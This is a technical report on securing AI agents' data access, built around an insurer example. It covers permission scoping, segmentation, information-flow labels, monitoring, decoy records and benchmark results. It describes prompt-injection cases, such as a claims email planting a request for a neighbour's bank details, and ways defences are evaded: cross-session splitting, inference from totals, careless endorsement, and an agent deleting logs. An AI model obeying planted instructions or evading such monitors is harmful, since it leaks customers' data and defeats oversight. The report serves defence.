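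The software also narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another. Each agent's scope S consists of the resources R it may use, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations X it may not perform. The scope after delegation is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits the prohibitions from both. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received a read-only task and could not have made the payment.

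Muruaga proves that if the software approves actions one at a time and the list covers at least one necessary pair of actions for each prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. The proof does not show how to write such a list. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list.

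AgentDojo, another benchmark, contains everyday tasks in which some of the content carries malicious instructions. Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and simulated this by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The software cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of theft and the setting, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for deletion and similar damage, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for tampering, such as false calendar entries.

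Protection made the agent less useful. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task.

| AgentDojo setting | No protection | With simulated human approval | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

The overall loss was 8.6 percentage points with simulated approval and 13.9 in strict mode, which refuses any action that would need approval. Real approval would also take staff time, and tired staff might approve an attack. The software adds almost no delay: 99% of checks take no more than 0.24 milliseconds.

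An attacker can still split a theft across two sessions, because the history resets with each session. Harmful actions that need no combination can also get through. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm rather than data theft succeeded despite the full list. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed both the defence and the most adaptive attacks.

The insurer's agent has to read a customer's data and then email that customer, so forbidding this combination would stop it from working. Muruaga lets an organisation lift a restriction for a declared task, but an attacker could then use the same combination through a planted instruction. A better option is to define narrower actions, such as "read another customer's record", or to label the data with the person it concerns.

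### Twenty segments and a fraud check

Suppose the insurer divides its customers into 20 equal segments and gives each segment its own agent and login. Each agent can then reach 5,000 customers instead of 100,000. Column rules and task credentials reduce its access further.

| Control | Customers within reach | Values within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 20 segments | 5,000 | 200,000 |
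| 20 segments and five permitted columns | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Credential for one claim | 1 | 5 |

The segments limit the damage if the credential service fails or issues a credential that is too broad, even though the last row makes them look unnecessary.

How the insurer divides customers into segments also affects how much data an agent can expose. If it divides them by region, all 60 people on one street will probably be in the same segment, and an agent that follows a planted instruction to fetch their full records could still retrieve 2,400 values. If the insurer assigns customers at random, the agent can reach only about three of the 60, or 120 values.

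Random segments make fraud harder to find, though. In the earlier fraud example, the bank account on a claim had received payments for eight other customers. There is a (19/20)⁸, or about 66%, chance that none of them is in the claimant's segment, in which case the agent would see nothing suspicious. Regional segments would work better if all eight lived nearby, but a careful fraudster could use addresses around the country.

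The database can still make the comparison across all 20 segments. When a claim arrives, the claims system can send the claim's bank account number to a fixed database function that returns only a count of matches. If staff then approve an investigation, a separate credential can give access to the matching customers' records in other segments. The agent should not be able to choose the account number, because it could then test whether any account number belongs to a customer.

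### How data still crosses segments

An agent can get around a division if the rules cover only some of the tables. The insurer might restrict the customer table to segment 7 but forget the payments table, which lists every customer's name and bank account. An agent could then read the payments table directly or join it to another unrestricted table. Every table that contains customer data needs its own rule, and so does every copy made for reports.

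Shared memory can also undo the division. If the 20 agents add lessons to one file, an agent may write that a named customer's claim failed because of an earlier flood, and the other 19 can read it. The insurer could require a person to approve shared lessons, or allow only facts about suppliers.

Cached results are copies that software keeps to avoid repeating work. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain available after the agent loses access to its source. If the insurer moves a customer from segment 7 to segment 12, the segment 7 agent may still have the record in its cache or context. Removing that agent's database permission only prevents new reads, so the insurer also has to clear those copies.

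Access is harder to control when permitted data reveals restricted data. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that may not see salaries but may see hourly wages and hours worked, which together reveal roughly the same thing. Their benchmark does not count such a query as a violation because it uses only permitted columns.

Totals can reveal individual records too. Suppose the agent is not allowed to read individual medical payments but can calculate totals for its segment. It finds that the segment received £412,000 this year, and that everyone except the residents of one house received £404,000. That household therefore received £8,000. Both queries are allowed, and a minimum group size would not block them, because both groups contain thousands of people.

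The database could refuse to return a total that differs from an earlier one by only a few people, but it would have to keep a record of previous queries, including those from other agents. Differential privacy adds carefully measured random noise to results, which mathematically limits what they reveal about any one person. But each answer uses up part of that limit, and Lahjouji and Colaco consider tracking its use across an agent's whole session an unsolved problem.

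## Tracking data after the agent has read it

The insurer's claims agent has to read a customer's bank account number to pay a claim, but this does not mean it may also put the number in an email. Once the number is in the agent's context, row rules and task credentials can no longer protect it. Information-flow control covers this stage by labelling each piece of data, copying the label to anything the agent makes from that data, and checking the label before each outgoing action. Dorothy Denning published the underlying theory for ordinary computer programs in 1976.

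### Labels for secrecy and trust

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the labels that recent agent systems use. A secrecy label lists the people who may receive the data, called its readers. A trust label marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have written or altered it, and as trusted otherwise. When an agent combines data x and y into z, the result takes the stricter label on both counts:

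ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

So z is trusted only if both x and y are, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

The rule is rather coarse for a language model, because any part of the context could have influenced the model's next sentence and nobody can reliably tell which part did. The software therefore normally gives everything the model writes the combined label of its whole context.

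Microsoft already sells partial versions of both labels. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have taken the highest sensitivity label found in the data it used. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) demonstrates this with a report on a fictional company takeover. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a cruder rule about trust, a setting, off by default, that lets administrators stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. The insurer could not use such a setting for its claims agent, which has to read customers' emails.

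### The check before each action

Kolluri and colleagues set out two rules, which they take from an earlier system called FIDES:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may do something consequential, such as make a payment, only if everything in its context is trusted. The arguments that matter, such as the account to pay, must be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

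These systems allow an outgoing message if it satisfies either rule. An agent that has read only trusted material may therefore send secret data to someone who is not on the list, on the grounds that no attacker can have prompted it to. With this exception, an agent that had read only the insurer's own records could still send a plumber the customer's medical notes by accident. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, point out that an organisation can remove the exception to catch the model's own mistakes, though this causes more interruptions. The insurer should probably remove it for medical notes and bank details.

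Software outside the model has to make these checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action runs, FORGE follows these links backwards and collects the labels on the earlier events. In the paper's example, an agent reads a supplier's document that contains planted instructions, opens a confidential file and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both untrusted and secret data. It would allow an email that depended only on a public document.

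FORGE assumes that the model might attempt anything, and does not need it to recognise an attack. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's records are accurate.

### A claims email with planted instructions

Suppose the attacker is a real customer of the insurer. Their claim describes a burst pipe and includes a line telling the agent to look up the neighbour's bank details and add them to its reply. The table shows the label on the agent's context at each step if the agent obeys.

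| Step | Trust | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The claims system opens the task | Trusted | Claimant, claims staff |
| The agent reads the email | Untrusted | Claimant, claims staff |
| It reads the claimant's record | Untrusted | Claimant, claims staff |
| It reads the neighbour's record | Untrusted | Claims staff |

The agent's reply fails both rules and is blocked, because the context is untrusted and the claimant is no longer a permitted reader. A list of approved addresses would have let this email through, since the claimant's address is on file. Encoding or rewording the bank details would not help the attacker, because the reply takes its label from the context, not its wording. The agent has still read the neighbour's record, so the insurer also needs a credential that limits the agent to one claim.

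Used alone, the labels that keep the agent secure also stop it from settling an honest claim. The agent can tell the claimant how much the insurer will pay, because the claimant is allowed to read everything in the context. But it cannot make the payment, because it has read an untrusted email. It cannot book the plumber either, even if the insurer lists the plumbing firm as a reader of the customer's address. The address is now in the same context as the bank account number, which the firm is not allowed to read, so the combined label excludes the firm.

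### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) avoid much of this problem by using a model in two separate roles, building on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. A planner decides which tools to call but does not read untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and answers questions about it, but cannot call tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

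For the burst pipe, it could work like this:

1. The planner receives the task "settle a burst-pipe claim" and the policy number from the claims system. The email goes into a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the repair cost, which goes into another variable.
3. The software fetches the customer's address, phone number and bank account number and keeps each in its own variable.
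4. The planner sends the address and phone number to the plumber, and the repair cost and account number to the payment tool.

The planted line reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot look up a neighbour. The booking goes through because the address keeps its own label. The attacker can still influence the repair cost, which remains untrusted. If the payment rule requires a trusted amount, a staff member must confirm it. This seems reasonable, since a claimant could exaggerate the cost without any planted instructions.

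The two systems differ when the plan depends on the email's content. In the earlier example of the empty house, the agent can learn only from the email that it has to check the cover for unoccupied homes. CaMeL's planner writes a program, and Kolluri and colleagues explain that its plan cannot depend on later results, so it would have to include that check from the start. FIDES lets the planner open a variable and read the email, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it can do next.

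Separating the roles stops many attacks before the software checks any labels. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Labels matter for the other 47, where a legitimate plan already contains the steps the attacker wants, such as a payment.

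The LLMbda paper also reports errors in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL can lose track of a secret that affects which steps a program takes, and the code that retries a failed plan lies outside the tracked part of the system. LLMbda, the paper's own language for writing agents, has a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which means that changing the secret data cannot change what an outsider sees, except for whether the program finishes.

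### The cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The FIDES policy forbids consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text. Their own provenance policy allows or blocks each action separately, based on whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Under this policy, an agent can act after reading untrusted text, provided the text did not determine the action or its target.

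Each setting was tested five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. All the settings below include AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
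| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies were about equally secure, but the provenance policy allowed nearly twice as many harmless tasks. It was also faster than the FIDES policy, averaging 7.70 seconds per run against 10.18, though the built-in defence alone averaged 5.93. The simple filter on tools did surprisingly well, but it offers no guarantee because it cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires, such as one that changes the recipient of a payment.

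The 33.2% figure probably doesn't represent the performance of FIDES as a whole. Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, apparently without the variables that keep untrusted text away from the planner. When Kolluri and colleagues tested a different model, o3-mini, it completed 35.5% of tasks without human help using labels but no variables, and 50.1% using the full FIDES design.

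CaMeL's policies also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning on the policy checks cut the number of successful runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. They cite a similar result for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and eight with them on.

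Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda that keeps its checks always on. It succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Much of the difference seems to come from endorsement, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. The agent may write endorsements into its plan, but only before it sees any outside data. When endorsements were prohibited, successes fell from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5 and from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus. With only 16 different tasks, gaps of a few runs mean little, but CaMeL's loss of nearly half its successes is stronger evidence.

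### Asking a person

When a check fails, the software can ask someone to approve the action instead of blocking it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how to measure the burden of these checks. Many commercial agents already request approval before they do anything consequential, but earlier studies compared protected agents that received no approvals with unprotected ones that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. A fairer comparison counts how often each agent has to ask for approval.

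Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. It has access to the labels and the rules, so it can plan around them, and it must justify opening a variable before it does so. The table gives results on AgentDojo with o3-mini. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and the others ask only when a check fails.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
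|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts assume that people approve every harmless request and refuse every harmful one.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a careless endorsement can do more damage than a careless approval. If a claims handler endorsed the burst-pipe email without noticing the extra line, the agent's context would count as trusted. Under the either-rule policy for messages, the agent could then send the neighbour's bank details to anyone.

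Kim and colleagues tested the choice between blocking and asking on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Their software, Flowsh, is a shell, the command line through which an agent runs programs and handles files. The effects of a command are hard to predict, so Flowsh tracks which files and websites the command reads. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then checks them. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be taken back once a server has received them. Labels stay attached to files, so they still apply in later sessions.

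The tests used 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, with three runs per task. The unrestricted agent in the table had to ask whenever its setup could not guarantee that an action was safe.

| | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
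|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent, asking | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh, asking | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh, blocking | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

Blocking reduced completion far more on the office tasks, where the results depended on how the data was labelled. When all the data for a task was trusted, Flowsh completed all 18 runs without approvals, even if the data was secret. When the data was untrusted but public, it completed all six. When a task involved both untrusted and secret data, it completed only six of 27 runs without approvals and 21 with them. The insurer's claims agent always works with both kinds, because it reads strangers' emails alongside customers' records. People will therefore need to approve some of its actions, however good the software is.

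Fewer requests should also lead people to read them more carefully. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and become less attentive as the requests accumulate. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model in the asking version of the test, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack. However, the approver in these tests never made a mistake, and nobody has yet shown that real people decide better with the information Flowsh gives them.

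Flowsh adds between a third of a second and nearly a second to each shell command. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually charge for.

### Recovering after a block

An agent that receives only a refusal may try the same thing again or give up. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) presents a monitor that returns ways to proceed along with the refusal. The agent might first complete a missing step, get approval for that one call, or pass the data through an approved tool that removes the secrets. It can also start a temporary branch, a copy of the agent that reads the untrusted material in its place.

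The branch may return only values in a form fixed in advance, such as a whole number or a choice from a short list. At the insurer, a branch could read the email and return the type of damage and the number of rooms affected. The planted line could not reach the main agent's context through these values. The branch could still return a false value, so the insurer would have to decide whether to trust it.

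APPA completed between 88% and 90% of runs on 20 simulated corporate workflows, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 protected runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without branches. Security stayed the same in both cases, so the recovery features account for most of the usefulness. Because Kravchenko works for Archestra, a company that sells software for controlling agents, and the team devised the workflows itself, the absence of successful attacks is less informative than the effect of removing each feature.

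Explaining a refusal can even make an agent more successful than it was without any checks. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service, where the rules covered things such as refunds and cancellations rather than secrecy. All the agents had the rules in their prompts, but enforcing them with FORGE raised success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models. Most of the gain came from tasks where FORGE had blocked something, because the agent was then told the reason and could correct its mistake.

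### What AgentDojo can still test

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation for two reasons. Frontier models resist its standard attacks without any added defence, so an attack success rate of zero no longer shows that a defence works. Its tasks are also short and have a single goal, so they rarely test whether an agent can keep working after reading untrusted data. The FORGE test used GPT-4o, an older model that is still vulnerable to the standard attacks, which succeeded in 25.2% of runs without any defence.

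A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against one adapted to it. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers got past a dozen defences that rely on training or prompting a model to resist. Kim and colleagues' tests instead assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Under that assumption, all 51 attacks succeeded against an unrestricted agent that never asked for approval, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. The tests measure whether the software stops attacks when the model fails, not how often GPT-6.2 Sol would obey planted text in practice.

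AgentDojo remains useful for measuring how many harmless tasks a policy blocks. Because its tasks are short, it probably underestimates how often this happens in longer work, where labels have more time to spread.

### Label creep

In the fraud case described earlier, the claimant's bank account had already received payments for eight other customers. Once the agent has read all nine customers' records, only claims staff may read its context, so it can no longer email any of the customers, even to tell the claimant that the payment will be a week late. This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block harmless actions. The combined label can get stricter but never looser, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label has blocked a message, further reading cannot unblock it.

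Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied whether organisations can avoid label creep by arranging their agents differently. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, they simulated the spread of labels without language models. Most experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others, and the software divided the calls among five or more agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label. Any agent that received labelled information kept the label, including agents that only passed the information along. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

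The label spread least when agents could contact each other directly. With four sensitive calls, the share of calls under the label was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a central agent than with the ideal layout for each task. The central agent picked up the label and passed it on. Adding agents also reduced the spread, because each one had a separate context, but it gives an organisation more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have ten connections, while 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the spread in every layout.

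The simulation counts every call under the label as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of them, so its percentages do not predict how many tasks would fail. The comparison between layouts is more useful. At the insurer, a separate fraud agent could read the eight records and leave the claims agent's context clean. But the fraud agent eventually has to report something, and its report carries the strict label. Even the ideal layouts left many calls under the label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design also needs some way to relax labels.

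### Declassification

Declassification is an authorised relaxation of a secrecy label that lets data go somewhere it otherwise could not. The insurer could approve a standard message, "We need another week to review your claim", and let the agent send it regardless of what is in its context. Even this message reveals a little. If the insurer sends it only when it suspects fraud, the claimant can work out that they are under suspicion.

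Small releases of information can also add up. FIDES has an optional rule that allows answers from a small set, such as yes or no, because each can reveal only a little. Its developers left the rule off in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer cannot tell from a single run whether such an answer was harmless or a leak, and that an attacker who can ask many yes-or-no questions may recover the whole secret.

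Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia. Whether a secret may be released depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have a person approve each message. An approval in APPA also covers only one exact call and does not change the label, so the next email needs its own approval. This is slower than relaxing the label once, but a mistaken approval releases only one message.

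Endorsement carries a comparable risk for trust labels. Only two of 1,296 attack runs against Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded, both on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file because it could not do the task otherwise. Labels could have prevented this only by blocking honest requests of the same kind. The damage is limited, however, because the proof behind LLMbda guarantees that endorsing data as trusted cannot loosen any secrecy label.

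The insurer would face the same problem if it told its agent to pay any repair invoice as written. Checking the invoice against the plumber's booking would be safer than endorsing it.

### When Copilot ignored its labels

Labels protect data only if the software acts on them everywhere. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, even though administrators had set a rule to keep such emails away from it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes the fault, drawing on Microsoft's advisory. Customers reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

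No attacker was involved, and the labels were correct. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft replied that the summaries had not reached anyone who lacked access to the original emails. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, gives a more serious account and attributes privacy breaches to the fault. If Microsoft is right, little data reached the wrong people. But the rule was meant to keep the emails away from Copilot regardless of who was asking, and it failed for at least several weeks. The exposed text may also have included emails that users received, since TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that threads in those folders presumably include incoming emails.

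The fault broke the first of the two conditions for FORGE's guarantee, because data reached the model by a route that the check did not cover. A simple test could have revealed the fault. Office 365 IT Pros ran one after the fix, sending a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The insurer could run the same test with an invented customer by placing a labelled record in every table, folder and index the agent can search, and could repeat it whenever the software changes.

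## Monitoring agent activity in real time

Monitoring is meant to reveal problems like the Copilot fault sooner. Software records what an agent does with data as it works, checks the record for signs of a leak, and warns somebody or stops the agent if it finds any.

### What to record

A log of final answers would miss most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues found. The problem was worst in healthcare, where 62.4% of runs leaked data through messages or memory but not in the final output, compared with 24.6% in corporate work. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools 62% to 86% of the time.

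The log therefore has to cover every step. For the burst-pipe claim, it could look like this:

| Event | What to record | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | The query, and which rows and columns came back | One customer, five columns |
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and the destination | Address and phone number, sent to the plumber |
| Memory write | What the agent stored, and for which customer | The note about the burst pipe |
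| Message between agents | Sender, recipient and contents | A handover to the fraud agent |
| Permission check | The request and the decision | A refused request for medical notes |
| All of these | The time, the agent, the task and the person it is acting for | Claims agent 7, on this customer's claim |

The last row is easy to leave out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which user's request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. Without the task number, a monitor could not link a search for a whole street to a burst-pipe claim.

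*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a detection system that Uber runs on its employees' computers. It records the user's request and the agent's reasoning as well as the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the computer's login keys and contacts a website. Ordinary security software would record the file access and the connection, but without the user's request it could not detect that both were unrelated to the ticket.

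### Logs that the agent cannot change

Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). An agent might also delete logs because somebody asked it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partner agencies give the hypothetical example of a malicious insider who tells a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

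Some systems add a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so editing an entry later breaks the chain. A hash chain does not help if the agent's software never recorded an event, or recorded a false one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 such omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The insurer should therefore have its database, mail server and payment system write the log, because the agent cannot read a record, send an email or pay anyone without going through them.

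The Five Eyes agencies also recommend that organisations:

- monitor tool calls, memory and internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs;
- keep one audit log for all exchanges between agents;
- compare behaviour with rules or a normal baseline, and alert staff or pause the agent when it departs from them;
- use several independent monitoring systems, and check agents' own reports against the logs;
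- limit the rate at which agents use resources.

Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and their logs are often so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

### Rules, normal behaviour and content

A fixed rule raises an alert when the agent does something specific, such as reading more than three customers' records for one property claim. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but someone has to think of each one in advance. Anomaly detection instead learns what an agent normally does and flags anything unusual. If the claims agent usually reads one record per claim, reading 60 would stand out even without a rule.

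Both methods can miss many anomalies. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested them alongside three language models on 75 scenarios built from computers' security logs, 51 of which contained an anomaly. A rule-based tool caught 16 and a statistical anomaly detector caught 13. The best language model caught 45, but also flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios. The test was small and did not concern AI agents specifically, but the difference is large.

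Examining behaviour alone may also be a mistake. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, argues that what matters is whether an agent is authorised, because it does what its user asked with its user's rights. For the insurer's outgoing emails, authorisation again depends on whose details they contain.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much access to the content of tool calls improves attack detection. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors that saw only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored about 64%. Detectors that were given the text of the arguments and responses scored at least 89%, and the best scored 97.5%. A metadata detector appeared to score almost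 90% when the same tasks occurred in its training and test data, probably because it had memorised the tasks. Other published detection rates may have the same flaw. Because the detector needs the whole session, it can help investigate a theft afterwards but cannot stop one in progress.

The share of leaks caught also depends on the type of scanner. On 1,000 pieces of agent traffic, El Yagoubi and colleagues caught only 18% of leaks by searching for planted marker strings and known formats. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless pieces.

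### Decoy records

The insurer could also use the invented customer from its label tests as a decoy. A decoy is an entry that no genuine task needs, so any access to it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea as honeytokens, which include fake accounts, files, database records and credentials.

If a table has m real records and k decoys that an attacker cannot tell apart, the chance that one record chosen at random is a decoy is

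k / (m + k)

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) applies this formula to fake credentials and also multiplies by the chance of detection. Suppose the insurer adds 50 decoys to a segment of 5,000 customers, and the database detects every access to a decoy. An attacker copying random records would have about a 45% chance of touching a decoy within 60 records and a 95% chance within 300. But an attacker who wants one street's bank details would touch a decoy only if one had an address there. The decoys should also have rare surnames, so that the agent's ordinary searches seldom return them.

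Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models that were attacking a mock records service. In two exploratory sessions, the agent ignored the decoy files and pages because it had already found a real key on a debugging page. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of that page, with 20 sessions each:

| Debugging page | Attacks that exported records | Attackers cut off |
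|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft. The fake key also made the attempt detectable, which would matter if the attacker was likely to try something else next.

Decoys rely on honest users leaving them alone, but even legitimate agents may use them. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it had found, and the software cut it off. Ghifiardi therefore favours responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the tests.

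Some decoy documents contact their owner when somebody opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails when a service strips out active content, as software typically does when preparing a document for a language model. Having the insurer's database raise the alarm itself would be more reliable.

### How much a monitor catches

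Uber's ADR system examines sessions in two stages. A model that is cheap to run clears the obviously harmless sessions and passes on the rest. A stronger model investigates those, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policy. Li and colleagues tested ADR and three other detectors on a benchmark of 302 tasks that they built partly from Uber's experience.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 harmless tasks |
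|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR caught 67% of the attacks with no false alarms. Its lead was smaller on AgentDojo, which other researchers designed. ADR caught all 38 attacks there and ALRPHFS caught 32, each with three false alarms among 55 harmless tasks. ADR used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in these tests, so a version with current models might do better.

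ADR caught all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of the five attacks that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases of each type are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but permission abuse is the type closest to the insurer's problem.

### Alerting and blocking

A monitor can let an action go ahead and alert someone, or it can block in line, holding the action until a check has passed, as the label checks in the previous section do.

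Uber started with software that collected records from each computer once an hour and raised alerts. It found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that had gone outside the company's network by mistake, often before the alert appeared. Uber then added a small program that scans each prompt before the coding agent receives it and blocks the prompt if it finds a credential. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%, but this figure does not measure how many it missed. Simple pattern matching works well here because keys have recognisable formats.

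Blocking also stops some legitimate work. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removes unneeded fields from messages between agents and from shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut leakage through those channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents needed to share data.

A monitor's speed limits which actions it can block. ADR took 18.5 seconds per task on average, and about 30 seconds when it used the stronger model. The insurer could accept that delay before a large payment but not before every database query. It could block actions based on quick checks, such as whether an outgoing email contains another customer's account number, and use slower analysis to raise alerts.

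### How many records an agent can take

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. If an agent can reach N records and reads r records per unit of time, and the insurer takes time t to stop it, then

records lost ≤ min(N, r × t)

Here t is the time from the first improper read until access ends, including the time taken to detect the problem. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

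| Records within reach | Reading rate | Time to stop | Most that can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 a second | 30 minutes | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 a second | 30 minutes | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 a second | 0.3 seconds | 30 |
| 100,000 or 5,000 | 60 an hour | 30 minutes | 30 |

At 100 records a second, an agent can take an entire 100,000-record customer table in about 17 minutes, or a 5,000-record segment in 50 seconds. Monitoring with a half-hour response time is too slow to protect any records in either case, but segmentation limits the loss to 5,000 records.

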